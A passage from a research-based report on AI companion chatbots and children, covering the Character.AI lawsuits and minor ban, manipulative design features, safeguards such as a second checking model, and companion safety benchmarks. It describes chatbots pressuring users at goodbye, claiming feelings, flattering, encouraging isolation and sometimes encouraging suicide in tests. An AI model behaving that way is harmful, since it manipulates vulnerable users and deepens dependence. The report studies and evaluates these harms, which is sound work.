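In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. When a defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge must assume that the allegations are true and decide only whether they would justify a lawsuit, so Conway made no findings about what had happened.

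Other families sued. In Texas, parents alleged that a chatbot had told their autistic 17-year-old about self-harm and, when he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. A second Texas family said their daughter had encountered sexual content from the age of nine. In Colorado, the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta alleged that she had repeatedly told a character about her suicidal thoughts before her death in November 2023.

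In January 2026, court filings showed that Character Technologies, its founders and Google had agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms were not public, and the parties still had to complete the details. The Garcia case never reached a trial, so no jury weighed the messages against the other circumstances of the boy's life.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

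On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited their open-ended chat to two hours a day and planned to reduce that further. The company said it was responding to questions from regulators, safety experts and parents. Minors could still make videos and stories with characters, and the company introduced interactive fiction in which they choose what happens next from a set of options.

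The change removed private, unlimited conversation, which attachment and most of the alleged harms depend on, but kept some of the creative play. Children could still use the service, and some may have kept chatting by giving a false age or moving to another app.

The ban also took characters away from teenagers who were attached to them, with less than a month's notice. A study comparing these teenagers' sleep, mood and time with friends before and after could have shown whether stopping helped them, hurt them or made little difference.

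### Why no particular age follows from the evidence

Researchers have not followed children who grow up with AI characters into later childhood or adulthood. The toy studies lasted from a single session to two weeks, and none measured later friendships, language or mental health. Researchers have also not run trials in which children use headsets to interact with generative characters. Grover and the virtual schoolchildren in the London study that linked bullying to suspicion were all scripted.

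These gaps make it impossible to derive an age limit from data. Most headset makers set a minimum age of 10 or 13, and Meta lowered its own from 13 to 10 in 2023 for parent-managed accounts. Kaufman and colleagues find no robust evidence for such limits and attribute them to caution, legal liability, market acceptance, political pressure and headset size. Studies do find differences between ages, for example in whom 5- and 7-year-olds trust, but these differences reflect gradual changes and vary from child to child, and a lonely 16-year-old may be at greater risk than a sociable 12-year-old.

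A fixed age can still be a sensible rule, as it is for driving, because a company can't assess the maturity of every user. But there is no known age at which characters become safe, so the choice of 13, 16 or 18 depends on how much risk a society accepts and who should decide.

Some of the missing evidence on AI toys would be fairly easy to collect. Families who already intend to buy one could join a waiting-list trial, in which some children get the toy six months later than others, and researchers could compare the children's play and language over that period. Even this design would be hard to justify for AI companions with a record of sexual conversations.

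### Whether to keep children away

Supporters of exclusion argue that children should not be test subjects. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, says the long-term effects will not be known until the first generation with AI friends has grown up. In November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had already withdrawn the toys PIRG criticised. The coalition still found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. In December, consumer advocates called on states to ban such toys, Common Dreams reported in *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

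The case for access starts with measured benefits. VR distracts children from pain and anxiety during injections, dental treatment and burn care. Kaufman and colleagues consider this perhaps its only clearly established psychological use with children. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center (2026), a research group that studies children's media, worked with 10- to 12-year-olds and concluded that VR can promote well-being when designers focus on emotions, relationships and autonomy. Responsive characters can teach arithmetic, and some early-years practitioners expect that AI toys could eventually support language.

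Most of these benefits don't require an open-ended companion. A headset can distract a child during an injection without an AI character, and Dora discussed only maths. Excluding open-ended companions would therefore deprive preschoolers of little, since a narrower product, a picture book or another person could provide most of the same benefits. The toys also fail often, and children this young are poorly equipped to recognise the failures.

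The balance is less clear for teenagers. They can understand what a chatbot is, and some use one to practise difficult conversations or to ask about things they can't tell their parents. A ban may lead them to general assistants, which handled crises better in Brewster's tests, or to obscure apps with weaker protections. A teenager who already relies on a companion also needs help coping with its loss, and may be unwilling to ask for help if using it is forbidden.

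## Product features that deepen dependence and the safeguards against them

Many companion apps have features that keep users talking, and some could turn fondness into dependence. In an audit of six apps, five used emotional pressure when users said goodbye, and experiments showed that such pressure makes people stay longer. The evidence for safeguards is thinner. Researchers have measured how a plain goodbye from the character affects the length of a conversation and how often a second AI model catches manipulative replies, but not whether either safeguard reduces dependence. Limits on a character's gaze, distance or touch are mostly proposals. Regular reminders that a character is artificial, which some laws require, might even hurt distressed users.

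### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Users of AI companions often say goodbye instead of closing the app, so the software can detect when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of chat records. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

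The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o, playing a user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each final reply applied emotional pressure. The share of replies that did was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI, 13.5 per cent on Chai and zero on Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the five apps that used pressure, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent.

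The pressure came after only four exchanges, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. But the audit cannot show that anyone designed it. Users create many of the characters on these services, and a language model may play a clinging lover simply because such characters are common in fiction.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a GPT-4 companion, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

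| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complained that it was too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begged the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people significantly longer than the neutral reply did. The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times, which roughly matches the increase in messages, but time rose at most about sixfold.

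Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. For example, after a character grabbed one person's arm, the person replied that they might be free "after 8:00 pm EST".

The hint worked best and annoyed people no more than the neutral reply did. Complaints are therefore unlikely to make companies stop using it, whereas begging and grabbing might drive users away.

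Staying an extra minute and a half does not show dependence, however. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no pressing reason to leave, and they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas has since proposed that a companion's simulated distress keeps users from leaving by making them want to look after it. Guilt did not explain why people stayed with Jessie, but it might matter more to someone who has had a companion for two years, and the experiments did not include such people.

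### Clean exits and time limits

The simplest countermeasure is a clean exit, in which the character says a short goodbye without a question, a new topic or a complaint. The experiment's neutral reply was a clean exit. Jessie wished participants who received it a calm and peaceful day, and they left after an average of 16 seconds. The experiment did not follow participants after they left, so it does not show whether clean exits reduce dependence over several months.

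Some users find it hard to leave a character for good because they feel responsible for it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of the companion if they could no longer talk to it. The researchers suggest giving such relationships a happier ending, as some versions of the Tamagotchi digital pet did. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset children, but a well-kept one could grow up, find a partner and move away. The researchers did not test such an ending with an AI companion.

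Time limits are a less targeted safeguard. Character.AI limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending their access to it. Heavy use and dependence were correlated in the four-week ChatGPT trial, which gives some reason to try a limit, but a limit would do little for someone whose dependence came before their heavy use. It might also cut off a person in distress or send them to another app. To measure the effect, researchers would have to assign limits at random and track people's use of every chatbot, not just the limited one.

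If the character announces a limit in role, perhaps saying it is sad to leave the user, the limit becomes another emotional farewell. A plain message from the app avoids this.

### Interfaces that sell a relationship

Apps also pressure users through menus, prices and notifications. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five of the most popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on each app, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription, and others marked every questionable feature in recordings of these sessions. They counted 276 *dark patterns*, designs that steer users to act in the company's interest and against their own, whether or not anyone intended this.

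Many features that deepen dependence are familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Others exploit the user's relationship with the character. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade when the user tried to read them. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind the subscription offer and had it express pleasure when the user bought something. Replika also kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done while the user was away, and some entries seemed to invite personal disclosures in return.

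Sexualised avatars were common on some apps and rare on others. Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 instances of erotic or objectifying content, mostly images of women in revealing clothes or with exaggerated bodies. It showed such content before the user had stated any preference, and it sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Turning these off required changing at least four settings on two screens.

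The researchers sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation, and they saw only what a new user sees. They counted how common the features are but did not measure how the features affect people, so the counts don't show how much harm the features do.

The countermeasures are to make buttons the same size, turn notifications off by default, and limit sexual content to adults who ask for it. The study did not test these either, but they carry little risk because anyone who wants a feature can still turn it on.

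### Claims of feelings

Of the 171 humanising features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, 61 implied that the character had an inner life, with emotions, desires or hunger. Characters often claimed a bond with the user soon after meeting them. When the tester said they planned to delete the app, Nomi's character said that it "would miss you deeply" and Linky's asked why anyone would do that. HiWaifu's character walked away, and Paradot's sent a portrait of itself with a blank expression. These were single replies, so they show that such responses can happen but not how common they are.

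*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that this kind of behaviour matters. The experiment varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of attachment, including how sad people felt each week when the conversation ended. Attachment grew even as the conversations became less appealing. The researchers note that this isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the bond also deepens in healthy human relationships as the excitement fades.

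The result suggests that toning down such behaviour would weaken attachment, but banning all claims of feelings would also spoil harmless fiction. An innkeeper in a game can say he is hungry without pressuring anyone. The problem arises when a character directs a need at the user, for example by saying that it waited all day and cried. De Freitas would keep a companion's constant availability and empathy but remove its guilt appeals and distress at parting. This distinction is sensible, though his paper does not test whether users would become less dependent.

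### Affection scores

Linky, Paradot and Replika turn the relationship into a game by displaying a level that rises as the user does things with the character. Higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". At launch, xAI's Ani reportedly had an affection score that rose with attentive or flattering conversation, and a high score unlocked more revealing clothes and more sexual talk.

A score gives users a reason to return even when they have nothing to say, and it makes leaving feel like a loss because the points would be wasted. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* argues that such rewards, together with bots that seem to need daily attention, can make users feel obliged to look after a chatbot. It cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey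 did not separate the effect of the scores from the effects of the app's other features.

The countermeasure is to remove the affection score and let adults choose content in the settings. This would also help protect children, because a 13-year-old can earn affection as easily as an adult can. Rauh and colleagues recorded the existence of affection levels but did not record their effects on users. A company could find out what those effects are within weeks by hiding the score from a random half of its new users.

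### Excessive agreement

A companion that always takes the user's side, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*, may make friends who sometimes object seem tiresome. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which models learn to produce replies that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer replies that flatter them or share their opinions. A persona such as an adoring partner can make the problem worse because users expect adoration from it.

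In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their lives. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, and others used one that was more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

This experiment tested a safeguard as well as the problem, since a safer product would use a less agreeable chatbot. It also shows why companies might hesitate to offer one. However, the chatbots in the experiment were not companions, and wanting to use a chatbot again is only a small part of dependence.

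### SHIELD, a second model that checks replies

A developer can try to train a companion not to pressure or flatter users, or have another model check each reply. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) tested a checker called SHIELD. It is an ordinary language model instructed to look for five problems: encouraging over-attachment, violating consent or boundaries, role-playing abuse, manipulating the user into staying, and encouraging isolation. It issues a warning only if it finds one.

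The team used language models to write 100 test prompts. Ninety were about the five problems, and of these some were innocent and others were meant to provoke a bad reply. The other ten were unrelated technical questions. Five general-purpose models answered all 100 prompts, producing 498 usable exchanges. A psychotherapist on the team then judged each reply.

| Psychotherapist's judgement | SHIELD stepped in | SHIELD did not |
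|---|---|---|
| Concerning reply | 38 | 26 |
| Appropriate reply | 22 | 411 |

SHIELD caught 59 per cent of the concerning replies, reducing their share of all exchanges from 12.9 to 5.2 per cent. It wrongly flagged 5 per cent of appropriate replies. With briefer instructions, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more concerning replies. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect conventional hazards, caught none of them when used as the checker, which suggests that a standard safety filter may miss emotional manipulation altogether.

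More than a third of SHIELD's warnings were false alarms, and the proportion would probably be higher in ordinary use, because many of the test prompts were meant to provoke concerning replies. If only 1 per cent of a companion's replies were concerning and SHIELD's accuracy stayed the same, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore them.

Each test also consisted of one prompt and one reply, while dependence develops over weeks. "I missed you" is harmless once but may be harmful if a lonely user hears it every time they return from seeing friends. A checker would need the conversation history to notice this. The study counted a problem as solved once the reply was flagged and did not test how people respond to the warnings.

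Checking replies is harder in speech because words can't be withdrawn once they are spoken. The system must either hold each reply until the check is complete or risk having to cut itself off mid-reply. Holding replies adds to the delay, and in the hotel and museum experiment, delays above four seconds noticeably worsened conversations with virtual characters.

### Gaze, distance and touch

SHIELD analyzes only text, so it would miss a character that says goodbye politely while blocking the doorway. Embodied characters can try to keep users from leaving in ways that text characters can only describe. The table lists the main ways, with a possible safeguard for each.

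| Lever | How it could hold a user | Safeguard | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | The character looks hurt as the user turns away | A setting that reduces eye contact | Eye contact makes characters more plausible |
| Closeness | It stands between the user and the exit | A minimum distance | People back away from approaching figures |
| Touch | It takes the user's virtual hand | No touch unless the user turns it on | A written grab delayed people by about 47 seconds |
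| Following | It goes with the user from room to room | Fixed places and a command to leave | Companion users expected to feel intruded upon |

The evidence in the last column shows that these features affect people, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work. The evidence is least certain for touch, because reading about being touched on the arm may be quite different from seeing a hand there or feeling a controller vibrate.

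People also differ in what they find comfortable. Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026), in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, had 21 people wearing headsets ask an AI assistant about apps' privacy policies, once through a text panel and once through a humanoid avatar. Some found the avatar natural and engaging, but one "hated having someone stare". No fixed rule for gaze would suit all of these users, so it is better left as a setting they can change.

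The personal boundary that Meta added to Horizon Worlds in 2022 keeps human users' avatars roughly four feet apart. Applying the same limit to AI characters should be simple, since software controls where they stand. It would probably reduce fright and discomfort, but the personal-space experiments did not address whether it would also weaken attachment.

Two further safeguards concern the character's body as a whole. One is to let users decide when the character is visible and to whom. Chen and colleagues' participants said they wanted this for companions in mixed reality, but the control was not tested in a trial. The other is to introduce the body in stages, starting with text or voice, then a small figure, and only later a life-sized one. Users could then check whether they were sleeping less or seeing fewer friends before moving to the next stage.

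Staging is untested and could easily go wrong. If a companion gains a body as a reward for hours of conversation, staging works like another affection score. The next stage should therefore depend on the user's choice and perhaps a waiting period, never on how much they have talked.

### What a headset records

A headset has to track the head and hands to draw the scene correctly, and many models also track the eyes or film the room. According to Freiberger and colleagues, earlier research identified individuals among 55,541 people with 94 per cent accuracy from 100 seconds of movement data, though researchers dispute how well this works across applications. Gaze can also reveal mental effort and emotional arousal.

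These data could make the tactics described above more precise. A text companion has to wait for the user to type "goodbye", but a character with access to eye tracking could detect a glance at the exit and raise a new topic before the user speaks. It could also learn which subjects or outfits hold the user's attention, or wait until the user is alone. These uses are possible but were not observed in the research on headset tracking.

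*Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about talking to AI agents in extended reality, which includes virtual and mixed reality. Each person read about one version of the technology. The versions differed in whether the setting was virtual or mixed reality, whether the agent understood free conversation or only fixed commands, and where the speech was processed. None of these factors detectably affected people's acceptance or concern. People were generally open to the technology but worried about security and privacy, with average concern of about 3.7 on a five-point scale.

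Participants also ranked 12 kinds of data from most to least worrying. Location came first, followed by video and audio. Eye tracking was fifth, movement seventh, text eighth and body temperature last. The low rank for movement suggests people underestimate how easily movement data can identify them.

Only 190 participants had ever owned a headset, so the answers mostly reflect how people imagine the technology. The owners were less enthusiastic than the other participants, and nobody was asked about a companion they loved.

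One safeguard is to keep raw sensor data on the device and send the language model only the information it needs, such as that the user has sat down. Participants who read that their speech would stay on the device were not measurably less worried. The safeguard still protects people by limiting what a character can exploit, whether or not it reassures them. Its effect on dependence is unknown.

### Crisis response in role

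When a user may be suicidal, an AI companion has to recognise the danger, stop any role-play, respond kindly and put the user in touch with a person who can help. Chatbots often fail at this. In a test described in Psychiatric Times (2025), a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old to ten popular chatbots, and several encouraged suicide. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that a chatbot may delay referring a user to a person and may have no link to a crisis line.

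Role-play makes it harder to recognise when a user is in danger. A user who speaks as a dying knight may be enjoying a story, or may be in danger and expressing it only through the story. The last messages quoted in the Garcia lawsuit were about coming home, which a filter that searches for explicit words would miss. Asking the user directly, outside the fiction, is the surest way to find out, though it will interrupt some stories.

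When a user appears to be in crisis, the character must step out of role without seeming to abandon them. If a character playing a loving partner suddenly recites a helpline number in a flat, official tone, the user may feel rejected. One solution is for the character to keep its familiar voice while saying plainly that it is software and that a person can help now. It can say "This sounds serious" rather than "I'm worried", which would imply that it has feelings.

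Responding to a user in crisis is harder when the character has a body or the user is wearing a headset. The character's face and gestures have to change along with its words, or it might smile flirtatiously while discussing suicide. Someone in a headset cannot easily see their phone, so the app needs to offer a call from inside the headset or help them take it off. For a toy, the best response may be to alert a parent.

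Researchers have measured whether chatbots reply suitably, most directly in the 2025 test, where companions did so about 22 per cent of the time. It is harder to learn whether a suitable reply leads users to seek help, but an app could at least record how many people open the helpline link and compare different wordings.

### Reminders that a character is artificial

New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The idea is that people will become less attached if they remember what they are talking to. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

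Two researchers argue that most companion users already know the character isn't human. Neuro-sama's devoted fans, for example, readily call the character a technical project. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, and confiding brings people closer, so a reminder that it isn't human could even strengthen the bond. Someone who feels that only their companion supports them may also feel lonelier after such a reminder. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a suicidal user might want to leave this world to join the character.

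The concern that reminding users they are talking to software can hurt them rests on an argument rather than an experiment, and the evidence on each part of that argument is uneven. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else", which is consistent with the concern. But that person already knew they were talking to software, so the quotation does not show what a reminder would add.

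In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Labeling a reply as AI-written can therefore reduce the comfort it gives a distressed person, which may or may not slow the growth of attachment.

Another experiment casts doubt on the claim that people confide more in software. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people told a chatbot more when researchers presented it as human, even if they knew it was not. The study had only 22 participants and used short conversations. Both experiments varied how a conversation was introduced, whereas the laws require repeated interruptions. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings during two weeks of real chatbot use, but it asked about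 trust, caution and checking of answers, not attachment.

In an immersive environment, a reminder that appears in front of a character's face may also break presence, as the loading spinner seemed to do for one participant in the virtual café. This is useful for a user who is frightened or has lost track of time. But the effect may not last, because the place illusion tends to return after an interruption.

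Reminders that a character is an AI are better suited to correcting mistakes than to preventing attachment. Young children, people with psychosis and anyone who sincerely asks need a clear answer about what they are talking to, even if it interrupts the scene. An adult who has known for years that their companion is software learns little from a reminder every three hours, and a message about how long they have been talking might be more useful. If a user is in distress, the app could postpone a routine reminder and offer human help first, because the reminder alone takes away some comfort without replacing it.

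## How character AI is tested and what the tests miss

Researchers usually test AI companions by having one language model play a user and another score the conversation. In one such test, designed to provoke harmful replies, a judge model rated about 15 per cent of Replika's replies and 36 per cent of Character.AI's as harmful. The tests described here use only text, cover a few hours of conversation at most, and score what the AI writes rather than what happens to users. A year-long trial of whether giving an AI character a body makes users more dependent might need to recruit more than 1,000 people for each group, and it could still miss rare harms.

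### How a companion test works

The simplest tests send an AI companion one message, such as a declaration of love, and record the reply. In longer tests, a second language model plays the user. It is given a persona, such as a depressed woman who has stopped answering her sister's calls, and writes her messages in response to what the companion says. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the companion's replies against written criteria, such as whether it claims to have feelings or encourages the user to see friends.

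Language models judge most of the replies because a large test produces tens of thousands of them, more than psychologists could read. The scores depend on the companion, but also on how realistic the simulated user is and how well the judge applies the criteria.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, tested how chatbots reply to single messages based on what real users describe. They identified recurring behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or treating it as a therapist, in 53 detailed accounts of companionship from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Language models then wrote 368 messages covering 31 of these behaviours. Qwen-3 checked the replies for four traits that reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, claims of human qualities, efforts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that the AI is better company than people. It also checked for four traits that set boundaries,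 such as recommending human help or declining to play a human role.

All four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least. The rarest of the four traits was presenting the AI as better than human company, which worries many critics.

Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable. That describes Claude Sonnet 4, which set few boundaries when users mentioned problems such as depression or grief. It fits o3-mini less well, because o3-mini's replies to the same messages more often showed three of the four boundary-setting traits. The criteria are also debatable when applied to a single reply. An offer to listen at any time may be what a grieving person needs at that moment, and it becomes a concern mainly if the companion keeps taking the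 place of other support.

### Risk that builds up during a conversation

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how risk changes from one reply to the next. Their test, SIM-VAIL, uses simulated users, each with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user also wants one of six things, such as reassurance, approval for a risky plan or a close bond with the chatbot. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A judge scored 13 aspects of mental health risk from 1 to 10.

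Replies were most concerning for users with symptoms of psychosis or mania, and least concerning for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Replies to users who sought dependence on the chatbot were also among the worst. On the scale for overall concerning behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0, GPT-5 was next best at 3.0, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

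Scores rose as conversations went on. To find out whether one bad reply leads to others, the researchers replaced the first clearly concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's replies were less concerning, on average, over the next five exchanges. This supports checking replies as they are written, as the SHIELD system does, rather than waiting for a crisis.

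The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and a conversation ended early if they succeeded. The scores therefore show which situations a model handles badly, but not how often ordinary users get bad replies.

### Tests of finished apps

SIM-VAIL and INTIMA tested models directly, without the persona, memory and filters that a companion app adds. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the apps themselves with nine simulated users. Eight had depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a man who resents women for his lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable description of each user.

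Each simulated user had a paid Replika account, set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. After 40 exchanges of small talk, the user went through nine of 25 risky scenarios, four specific to its condition and five shared by all users, such as revealing bank details. According to the paper, GPT-5 judged 15.2 per cent of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful, but the paper's breakdown by persona adds up to 14.2 per cent. The researchers then repeated the test on Character.AI with two popular characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, avoiding characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend". There, 35.7 per cent of 1,586 replies were judged harmful.

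Most of the harm came from agreement rather than hostility. About nine in ten of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, including when the user planned something dangerous. When a depressed user talked about withdrawing from people, one reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." None of Replika's replies about active suicidal thoughts were judged harmful, but 62.5 per cent of its replies were judged harmful when a user with an eating disorder wanted to compensate for having eaten. The percentages suggest that each of these two figures is based on about 32 replies from two conversations, so repeating the test could easily change them.

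*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots under the same conditions. Six simulated people, from teenagers to an elderly person, were either thinking about suicide or planning it. In 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each, a judge counted harmful behaviours such as discouraging professional care or making suicide sound attractive. Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general chatbots. The general chatbots differed widely, with averages of 12.0 for Grok 4.3, 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. The average for companions also depends on the choice of characters, one of which was a "Bully Cheerleader".

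Replika did well on suicidal thoughts in one test and badly in the other, where even the best companion averaged 12 harmful behaviours per conversation. The app may have changed between the tests. The tests also counted different things. Liao and colleagues looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and could count several in one reply. A claim that an app is safe for suicidal users therefore means little without the test, the character and the date.

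### Skill, warmth and dependence

A good companion must do more than avoid harm. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scored 28 models from 1 to 10 on ten skills, such as recognising emotions, tolerating uncertainty and challenging the user gently. Each model had a 20-exchange conversation with each of 500 simulated users, once in Chinese and once in English. The team trained a model on real conversations to play the users. Each user had secrets at several depths, revealed more only if the companion earned their trust, and withdrew if it judged, lectured or rushed them.

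GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 shared the top places in English. The three models designed for role-play came 24th, 26th and 28th. The researchers conclude that many models offer warmth instead of real support. For example, telling a woman who dreads her wedding that she will be very happy sounds kind but dismisses her fear.

GPT-4o came 27th in both languages, although some of its users grieved when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. They may have valued the easy warmth that lowers a model's score, or the test may not capture something that helped them. Either way, people can become attached to a model that scores low on companionship skills.

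*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models released in 2026 against 26 sets of criteria. The set on emotional dependence is the most direct test of dependence. It has three criteria for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, and twelve for harmful behaviour, such as using pet names, expressing longing or encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents. Simulated adults and teenagers pressed the model for up to six exchanges.

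Models showed the helpful behaviour in 62.8 per cent of these conversations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 35 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the harmful behaviours most often, in 43 of 72 conversations. Models invited users to continue or come back in almost every conversation that tested for this. In one conversation, a user complained about an unsympathetic sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first said that an AI does not understand as a person does, but under pressure it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

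Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that models behaved less safely with teenagers, showing the helpful behaviours in 58.9 per cent of conversations compared with 66.7 per cent for adults. Each percentage is based on 90 conversations (three criteria, three scenarios and ten models), so the gap is seven conversations. For the twelve harmful behaviours, the difference between teenagers and adults was small enough to be due to chance. The test is therefore better evidence that models encourage dependence in general than that they do so more with teenagers.

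### How reliable the judges are

The tests differ in how thoroughly people checked the scores.

| Test | What it tested | Exchanges per conversation | Human check of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | 4 general models | 1 | None reported |
| SIM-VAIL | 9 general models | Up to 10 | 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Replika, Character.AI | About 15 per scenario | The researchers labelled 250 replies |
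| Liao and colleagues | 2 companion apps, 4 general chatbots | 20 | 6 experts reviewed the definitions, not the conversations |
| CompanionBench | 28 models, 3 of them for role-play | 20 | None reported |
| ImpactBench | 10 general models | Up to 6 | 19 outside experts gave 297 ratings |

A high rate of agreement can be misleading. GPT-5 matched the human labels on 86.8 per cent of the 250 Replika replies. But if about 15 per cent of those replies were harmful, as in the full set, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have matched about 85 per cent of them. The share of harmful replies that GPT-5 caught would be a more useful measure.

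Clinicians also disagree with one another. In SIM-VAIL, clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge was about as good as another clinician, but neither is precise enough to be relied on for a single doubtful reply. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft's Copilot was not among the chatbots tested.

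In ImpactBench, the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. This figure appears to rest on four criteria from a different set, so it is of little use for assessing the judgements on emotional dependence. The experts also thought the example conversations adequately tested the criterion in only 20 of 33 assessments.

Another problem is that judges may favour models from their own company. Liu and colleagues found that judges scored these models slightly higher, by about 0.2 points in English and 0.3 in Chinese, so the study used judges from three companies and corrected for how strict each one was. ImpactBench's only judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also tested and came second overall, behind another OpenAI model. Favouritism may not explain that ranking, since an Anthropic model did best at avoiding dependence, but a second judge would have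 helped to rule it out.

### What a transcript leaves out

These tests evaluate text, so they cannot assess a character's voice, gaze or movement. The transcript of "Don't go yet" would look the same whether the character was joking or sobbing. The judge also can't tell whether the character whispered from an arm's length away or called across a room.

Movement should be the easiest of these to test, because the software already tracks the positions of the character and the user. A tester could count, without a judge, how often a character comes within a metre of the user, follows them into another room or moves when they look towards the exit. People would have to rate recordings for tone and facial expression, at least until researchers had shown that a model's ratings matched human ratings. To separate the effect of delivery from that of the words, researchers could play the same lines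 in different voices or at different distances.

The tests are also short. In the longest, each simulated user exchanged 186 messages with Replika, which an enthusiastic user could do within days. In CompanionBench, only about 2 per cent of the models' replies earned a user's deepest trust, partly because each relationship lasted a single conversation. None of the tests would detect behaviour that appears only after months, when a companion has learned which subjects keep someone talking.

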